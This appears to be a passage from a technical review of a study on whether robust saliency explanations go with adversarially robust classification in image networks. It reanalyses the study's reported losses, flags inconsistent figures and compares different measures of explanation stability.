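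The SEP results are weaker evidence of how often explanation robustness and classification robustness occur together in networks that nobody has trained to separate them. SEP keeps the full adversarial training loss, which holds the labels steady whatever happens to the explanation maps. Chen and colleagues also used three different negative values of the weight λ across the four architectures on CIFAR-10, and they describe the correlation as disappearing when λ has an appropriate value. If they chose these values partly to preserve adversarial accuracy, its stability partly reflects that choice. A useful further test would add the explanation penalty to ordinary training. If steadier maps protect labels at all, adversarial accuracy should then rise above zero without PGD training.

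### Where adversarial accuracy changed

The largest clear exception on CIFAR-10 is MobileNetV2, whose adversarial accuracy fell from 23.81 to 15.30 per cent under SEP-neg. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet18 fell from 67.1 per cent to 56.51 under SEP-pos and 57.55 under SEP-neg. Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell less, from 16.12 to 13.19 per cent under SEP-pos, and both versions lowered adversarial accuracy on ImageNet by almost two points. MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 gained 1.41 points under SEP-pos and lost 0.76 under SEP-neg, which Chen and colleagues point out is the opposite of what would be expected from a positive correlation.

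Several of these networks lost adversarial accuracy mostly because they became worse at classifying clean images. MobileNetV2's clean accuracy fell from 51.51 to 35.43 per cent under SEP-neg. If we assume that the attack never corrects a wrong label, 46 per cent of the correct labels stayed correct under attack after adversarial training, and 43 per cent did after SEP-neg. Lost clean accuracy also explains most of the fall for ResNet18 on Fashion-MNIST and for the ConvNet trained with gradient maps, whose clean accuracy fell by about 12 points under both signs.

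ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 shows the reverse problem. Its adversarial accuracy barely changed under SEP-neg, from 29.09 to 29.32 per cent, but its clean accuracy fell from 67.22 to 39.17 per cent. On the same assumption, the share of correct labels that survived the attack rose from 43 to 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues cite this network as further support, on the grounds that SEP-neg hurt clean accuracy without changing classification robustness. But the network's behaviour under attack changed a great deal, and its adversarial accuracy stayed nearly constant because the fall in clean accuracy offset the rise in the share of labels that survived.

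Gradient masking could have produced some of that apparent gain. SEP-neg trains a network so that its explanation maps change a lot when the image changes, and most of the methods here build those maps from gradients. The jagged surfaces of unstable TRADES networks had already misled the same ten-step attack. If SEP-neg has a similar effect, either its true adversarial accuracy is lower than reported and the two kinds of robustness separate even further, or both measurements are unreliable, because the explanation attack also follows gradients. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack, or one that uses no gradients, would show how robust the labels are.

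The 8.6-point gain for ResNet18 under SEP-pos with gradient maps may be real, since SEP-pos lowers the curvature of the class score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained most of the benefit of adversarial training by lowering the curvature of the classification loss. But the ConvNet lost accuracy under the same kind of penalty, so the gain does not seem general.

### Irregularities in the figures

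The June 2026 version of the study contains several figures that cannot all be right.

- On Fashion-MNIST, the ConvNet's adversarial accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy in all three adversarially trained networks: 73.98 against 62.85 per cent for adversarial training, 86.81 against 69.88 for SEP-pos, and 76.89 against 62.75 for SEP-neg. An attack designed to cause errors should not improve accuracy. Swapping the two columns would give plausible values, but SEP-pos would still have gained seven points of adversarial accuracy, so this case would remain an exception.
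- The ResNet18 baseline for TRADES has the same starting loss, final loss, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy as the ConvNet baseline. It is almost certainly a copying error. Without the true baseline, the effect of SEP on that network is unknown. SEP-pos and SEP-neg can still be compared with each other: SEP-pos had half the final loss and 1.6 points more adversarial accuracy.
- The adversarially trained ConvNet on CIFAR-10 has a final loss of 6.906 × 10⁻⁷ in the main results and 6.206 × 10⁻⁷ in the λ sweep. The lower value is identical to the ordinary network's final loss. For TRADES with α = 1, the final loss is 10.946 × 10⁻⁷ in one table and 10.965 × 10⁻⁷ in another, and the second value matches the result for α = 2.
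- The conclusion says that flattening the landscape improves explanation robustness. In the tables, SEP-pos flattens the landscape and always has the lower final loss, which Chen and colleagues interpret as weaker explanation robustness. In their online summary, Chen and colleagues describe the results correctly: sharpening makes the maps harder to attack, and flattening makes them easier to attack.

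The losses reported for the SEP-pos ConvNet in the main CIFAR-10 comparison also don't match the table of training epochs. That table lists a 25-epoch network with exactly the same clean and adversarial accuracy, but with a starting loss of 4.388 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3.565 and a final loss of 1.605 instead of 1.269. Perhaps Chen and colleagues attacked the same network twice with different image pairs or settings. The losses differ by about a quarter, which is small compared with the fivefold gap between SEP-pos and adversarial training.

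The ConvNet results also depend on how the baseline was trained, and the study does not explain why the difference is so large. Madry-style adversarial training and TRADES with α = 1 give almost the same starting loss (16.913 × 10⁻⁷ and 17.271 × 10⁻⁷), but the explanation attack removes 59 per cent of it with the Madry method and 37 per cent with TRADES. As a result, moving from ordinary to adversarial training raises the final loss by 11 per cent with the Madry method and by 76 per cent with TRADES. Different attack settings could explain this just as well as a difference between the networks.

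None of these errors changes the order of the final losses, which is the same in every comparison with a usable baseline. They matter more for the finer claims, such as how much SEP-neg adds on the ConvNet, where the effect is about as large as the discrepancies.

Florida International University lists the study by Chen and colleagues as a 2025 article in *ACM SIGKDD Explorations Newsletter*, and its publication record shows no correction. Their summary links to the full paper but mentions no released code for SEP. The tables list no random seeds, and no independent replication of SEP appears to exist. Repeating the CIFAR-10 ConvNet experiment with several seeds would take little compute and would show whether SEP-neg has a reliable effect there.

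## How the measure of explanation robustness changes the answer

SEP-neg networks have the most robust explanations, as measured by final explanation loss, in all of Chen and colleagues' comparisons of training methods. But SEP-neg training rewards a network for changing its saliency maps under noise, so we would expect those maps to be the least stable. These can both be true because the final loss measures target resistance, not explanation stability. Target resistance is how far the attacked map remains from the map the attacker wanted. The two measures can disagree when some networks' maps are further apart than others' before any attack.

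### Concentrated maps start further apart

Suppose two saliency maps each spread a total importance of 1 evenly over k pixels, with no important pixels in common. They differ by 1/k at 2k pixels, so the squared distance between them is 2k × (1/k)² = 2/k. That is 0.02 when k is 100 and 0.2 when k is 10. A network whose maps highlight a tenth as many pixels therefore starts with ten times the explanation loss, even if its maps are no harder to change.

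This difference in starting loss carries over to the final loss. An attack that shifts a share m of the importance from the victim's pixels to the target's leaves a loss of 2(1 − m)²/k. An attacker would have to shift 68 per cent of the importance in the ten-pixel map to bring its loss down to 0.02, the loss of the hundred-pixel map before the attack. The two networks would then have the same final loss and count as equally robust, although the attack moved most of the importance in one map and none in the other.

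The example maps that Chen and colleagues show for CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. The SEP-pos network draws on more pixels than the adversarially trained one, and the SEP-neg network on fewer. The most extreme case is the SEP-neg ResNet18 trained on gradient maps, which has a starting loss of 8,282.990 × 10⁻⁷. If its maps add up to 1 and the loss is an average over 1,024 pixels, the squared distance is 0.85, about what two non-overlapping maps of two or three pixels each would give. Such a map would tell a user very little, but by final loss this network's explanations are the most robust on CIFAR-10.

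### Whether the maps add up to 1

Chen and colleagues do not say whether they rescale their maps. If they don't, the size of the gradient matters as well as its pattern.

The size of the losses on the small datasets suggests that they do rescale the maps. So does their use of the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, who make each map add up to 1 before comparing it with another. If the maps were unscaled, adversarial training would probably lower the starting loss, because it tends to shrink gradients, which would bring the maps closer together. Instead, the starting loss is higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training in all 19 combinations of dataset and architecture.

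The ImageNet results are harder to fit. If two maps have no negative entries and each adds up to 1, the squared distance between them is at most 2. Averaged over the usual 224 × 224 pixels, that limit is 399 × 10⁻⁷, but the adversarially trained network's loss starts at 1,281.71 × 10⁻⁷. The images may have been smaller (about 118 × 118 pixels at most), or the maps may have kept their negative entries, in which case the limit would not apply. The scaling therefore remains uncertain, and comparisons of raw losses between datasets mean little.

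### The share of the loss that remains

Dividing the final loss by the starting loss removes any factor that multiplies both. In the example above, the share of the loss that remains is (1 − m)² for any k. Chen and colleagues do not report this share, so the figures here are calculated from their published averages, as are the distances in the next part. A ratio of averages can differ from the average ratio over pairs of images.

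In the TRADES series, the share of explanation loss left is 0.60 under ordinary training (α = 0) and between 0.62 and 0.64 at every value of α from 0.5 to 10. Among the six adversarially trained networks, final loss and adversarial accuracy have the same rank order. The share left tends to fall as adversarial accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.89, but it varies by less than two percentage points, and the differences could be noise. Among these six networks, there is no sign that a more robust classifier loses a smaller share of its explanation loss.

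That first step seems to matter, since adversarial training with Madry and colleagues' method leaves a larger share than ordinary training in 17 of the 19 combinations. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the share rises from 0.44 to 0.68. More widely separated maps alone would not produce a larger share, so the association between adversarial training and target resistance remains after the correction.

SEP's effect largely does not. The table gives the results for three networks. Its last column is a lower limit on how far the attack moved the maps.

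| Network | Training | Final loss (×10⁻⁷) | Share of loss left | Minimum movement (×√10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.206 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| | Adversarial | 6.906 | 0.41 | 1.48 |
| | SEP-pos | 1.269 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| | SEP-neg | 7.590 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.130 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| | Adversarial | 21.879 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| | SEP-pos | 7.958 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
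| | SEP-neg | 36.276 | 0.52 | 2.35 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Ordinary | 63.52 | 0.55 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 742.43 | 0.58 | 8.55 |
| | SEP-pos | 156.16 | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| | SEP-neg | 905.25 | 0.63 | 7.69 |

SEP-neg ranks above SEP-pos in all 19 combinations when measured by final loss, but in only 12 when measured by the share of starting loss that remains. If each result were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur more than a third of the time. SEP-neg keeps the larger share on ImageNet, at 0.63 compared with 0.54 for SEP-pos, but the order reverses on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, where SEP-neg keeps 0.52 and SEP-pos keeps 0.67.

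### How far the maps moved

The published losses also put a limit on explanation stability. Let a be the victim's map at the start of the attack, b the map at the end, and t the target. The direct route from a to t cannot be longer than the route through b, so

‖a − b‖ ≥ ‖a − t‖ − ‖b − t‖.

The same holds for root-mean-square distances over all pairs of images. The typical movement of the map is therefore at least the square root of the starting loss minus the square root of the final loss. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, this gives √11.962 − √7.958 = 0.64 after SEP-pos and √70.159 − √36.276 = 2.35 after SEP-neg. This lower limit is larger for SEP-neg in 18 of the 19 combinations, all except MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100.

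One version of the study defines the explanation loss without the square. If the tables contain unsquared distances, the two limits for the ResNet18 become 4.0 and 33.9, in the same order.

Lower limits alone don't prove which map moved further, because a map can move without getting closer to the target. The triangle inequality also gives an upper limit, the sum of the two square roots. For the SEP-pos ResNet18 that is 6.28, which is above the lower limit of 2.35 for SEP-neg, so the comparison is inconclusive. But on Fashion-MNIST with the ConvNet, the maps moved by at most 10.71 after SEP-pos and at least 11.03 after SEP-neg. If the published losses are right, the SEP-neg maps must have moved further under attack. The same is narrowly true of the ResNet18 trained on gradient maps, with an upper limit of 5.93 for SEP-pos and a lower limit of 5.95 for SEP-neg.

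Chen and colleagues' Hessian analysis and SEP-neg's training objective both make it likely that SEP-neg maps are less stable than SEP-pos maps in absolute distance, although they are more robust when measured by the final loss.

Absolute distance is also biased, because shifting half the importance moves a ten-pixel map about three times as far as a hundred-pixel map. Dividing the lower limit by the starting distance would correct for this, but the result is 1 minus the square root of the share left, which brings back the mixed results of the previous part. It is still unclear whether SEP-neg maps are also less stable relative to their own scale. Chen and colleagues could answer this from the original maps, without further training, by comparing each attacked map with the map of its unperturbed image.

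### An attacker with a particular map in mind

The best argument for measuring robustness by the final loss is that some attackers want one particular map. Suppose an attacker wants the saliency map of a tumour image to highlight a chosen patch of healthy tissue. The attack succeeds only if the map ends up close to that target, regardless of how far it has moved. A network whose maps move a long way but still end up far from the target has resisted this attack. In their online summary, Chen and colleagues describe explanation robustness this way, as resistance to being pushed toward a target.

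The final loss also reflects a weakness that stability does not measure. A linear classifier has the same gradient map for every image, so its maps are perfectly stable but show nothing about what distinguishes one image from another. An attacker who wants another image's map already has it, so from this point of view the classifier should have a final loss of zero, as it does.

The defence is weaker for comparisons between networks, because each network's targets come from its own maps. SEP-neg spreads those maps apart, so its attacker's target is further away. A real attacker would probably have a fixed image in mind. Dombrowski and colleagues used an image of this kind as the target for one photograph. It showed a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. Using the same fixed targets for every network would make the final distances easier to compare, particularly if people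 also judged how close a map must be before they mistake it for the target.

An attacker who only wants to hide what the classifier relied on does not need a target explanation, as in the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. The relevant measure is then how far the attacker can move the explanation map from the original.

### Four measures on a four-pixel map

Researchers who measure stability still have to choose how to compare two maps. This example uses an original map of (0.52, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15), in which the first pixel dominates, and four ways a perturbation might change it. For the three similarity measures, 1 means no change.

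| Change | New map | Squared distance | Pearson | Kendall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry halves | (0.26, 0.085, 0.08, 0.075) | 0.087 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast falls to a tenth | (0.277, 0.242, 0.241, 0.240) | 0.079 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Two minor pixels swap | (0.52, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17) | 0.0008 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.999 |
| The two largest swap | (0.17, 0.52, 0.16, 0.15) | 0.245 | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

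Halving every entry affects only squared distance, and it would not affect even that if the maps were first normalized to sum to 1. Losing contrast does not affect Pearson correlation, even though the second map hardly singles out any pixel. Kendall's rank correlation gives the strangest result, because it falls much more when two minor pixels swap, which nobody would notice, than when a different pixel becomes dominant. A real map has thousands of pixels near zero, and their order can dominate the coefficient in the same way.

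Huang and colleagues mainly used Pearson correlation, Boopathy and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, and Chen and colleagues used squared distance, so their numbers are not directly comparable. A network can improve on one measure and get worse on another even if the experiments contain no errors.

Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two maps, has a simple relation to squared distance. If both maps have length 1,

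‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cos(a, b)).

If maps are scaled to length 1 instead of a sum of 1, two non-overlapping maps have a squared distance of 2 whether they use ten pixels or a hundred. This would remove the difference between concentrated and spread-out maps in the 2/k example, but not every effect of sparsity, since maps that use few pixels are also less likely to overlap.

The choice of distance also matters in training. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019), in which Singh and colleagues train saliency maps to resemble the image, compares cosine and Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10. Cosine distance led to better robustness. The suggested reason is that it ignores the large difference in magnitude between an image and its gradient.

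### When the output changes as well

An explanation map may change because the explanation method is unreliable, or because the network's output has changed and the map correctly reflects this. If a perturbation lowers the score for "dog" from 9 to 3 while the label stays the same, a faithful map probably should look different. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual robustness scores don't distinguish between these two cases, and so count weaknesses of the network as weaknesses of the explanation method. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* similarly attributes manipulated explanations mainly to fragile networks with very uneven decision boundaries.

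Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing maps only between similar images for which the network also gives similar outputs. An image x̃ counts as similar to x if it is within distance ρ of x and its score for the predicted class differs from that of x by at most δ. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the map of x and the maps of such images, so a low OSR means the explanation method is robust.

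To find similar images, they train a generative adversarial network for each test image. Its generator produces images, and its discriminator learns to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Extra terms in the generator's loss control the class score and keep the label the same. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, so the 150 images in Chen and colleagues' sample would take about two hours for each classifier.

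They then tested about eight explanation methods on a well-trained and a poorly trained network for each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image's explanation map with those of nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good network and fourth on the poor one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. Its rankings also matched between the two networks for MNIST and for a set of chest X-rays.

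A consistent ranking is useful for choosing an explanation method, but it doesn't show that the measure is right. The generator's loss, as printed, also penalizes falls in the class score of less than δ but not falls of δ or more, so it pushes the generator towards different outputs instead of similar ones. However, Kiourti and colleagues report that the scores of the generated images stay within δ of the original's.

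Kiourti and colleagues intend OSR to be independent of the classifier's adversarial robustness. If it is, finding no correlation between explanation robustness and classification robustness partly reflects how OSR is defined. The usual measures have the opposite problem, because an attack that keeps the label can still change a fragile network's scores a great deal, and a correlation may partly reflect those changes. Both kinds of measure are needed to tell whether adversarial training makes the explanation maps more stable or only the outputs they explain.

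OSR can't be used to rank networks without adjustment either. It uses the Euclidean distance between maps, so it depends on their scale. A score difference of 5 may also be trivial for one network but decisive for another. A fair comparison would require scaling the maps to a common length and setting δ relative to each network's margin.

A robust explanation is not necessarily a good one. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, or how well the importance of a set of pixels predicts the drop in the class score when those pixels are removed. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity.

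### Which conflicts disappear

The clearest apparent conflict is between the SEP results and the curvature studies. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues found that a Hessian penalty made explanation maps more stable, while Chen and colleagues found that SEP-pos, a closely related penalty, made explanations less robust. Both can be correct because the first result is about distance from the original map and the second is about distance from a target map.

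In a simple model, SEP-pos multiplies the difference between every map and the average map by the same factor c, which is less than 1. The maps then move c times as far under attack, which counts as better stability. The starting and final losses are both multiplied by c², which counts as lower target resistance, but their ratio, the share of the loss left, stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the starting loss after SEP-pos is 37 per cent of its value after adversarial training alone, so the model predicts a final loss of 8.19 × 10⁻⁷. The reported value is 7.958 × 10⁻⁷. Across all 19 combinations, SEP-pos lowers the final loss by up to 95 per cent but changes the share left by no more than a quarter of its value.

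The 2019 experiment by Dombrowski and colleagues is harder to reconcile with SEP because it also measured distance from a target. Smoothing the network that computes the maps left the attacked maps further from the target, whereas SEP-pos left them closer. The two results are compatible if smoothing made the maps harder to move but did not bring the maps of different images much closer together. Dombrowski and colleagues do not report the distances before the attack, so this explanation is untested. A smaller discrepancy also remains within Chen and colleagues' results. SEP-pos leaves a smaller share of the loss than plain adversarial training in 14 of the 19 combinations, which would not be expected from lower curvature.

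SEP does not contradict Boopathy and colleagues' proposition that a successful attack on the label must change the maps, because SEP's default maps are not complete and its explanation attack is meant to leave the label unchanged. Switching to Integrated Gradients would not be enough to test the proposition if the maps are rescaled. Suppose an attack changes a complete map from (6, 4) to (3, 2), so that the class score falls from 10 to 5. After rescaling, both maps are (0.6, 0.4). Rescaling removes the change in the map's total, which the proposition depends on, and Pearson, Kendall and cosine similarity do not measure it either.

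Measuring explanation robustness by stability instead of target resistance does not remove the disagreement with the "strong correlation" reported by Huang and colleagues. SEP-pos would then have the more robust explanations, but a correlation would require it to have the more robust labels too, and neither version of SEP consistently does. If stability differs between SEP-pos and SEP-neg by anything like as much as the starting loss does, SEP changes stability without consistently changing classification robustness, as it does with target resistance but in the opposite direction. If stability does not differ once the maps are scaled to a common length, SEP has mainly changed how far apart the maps of different images lie, and the experiments are much weaker evidence about the correlation.
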